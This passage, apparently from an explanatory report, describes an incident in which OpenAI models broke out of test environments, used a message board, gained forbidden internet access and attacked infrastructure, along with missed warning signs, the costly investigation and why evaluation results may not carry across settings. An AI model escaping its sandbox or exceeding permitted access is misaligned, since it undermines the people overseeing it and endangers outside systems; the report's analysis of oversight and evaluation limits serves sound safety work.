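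Some of the necessary information already existed. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. The observations had little value because they did not affect the decision to resume. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

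Checking what had happened also took a lot of time and money. One person spending a minute on each message would need about 29 working weeks to read them all, though the messages covered only about five days. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", and they merged two categories of messages because their AI classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

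When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An AI's record in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if the AI has no intention to behave differently under observation. If 300,000 checks with those instructions and software found no failures, indicating a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate without them could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.
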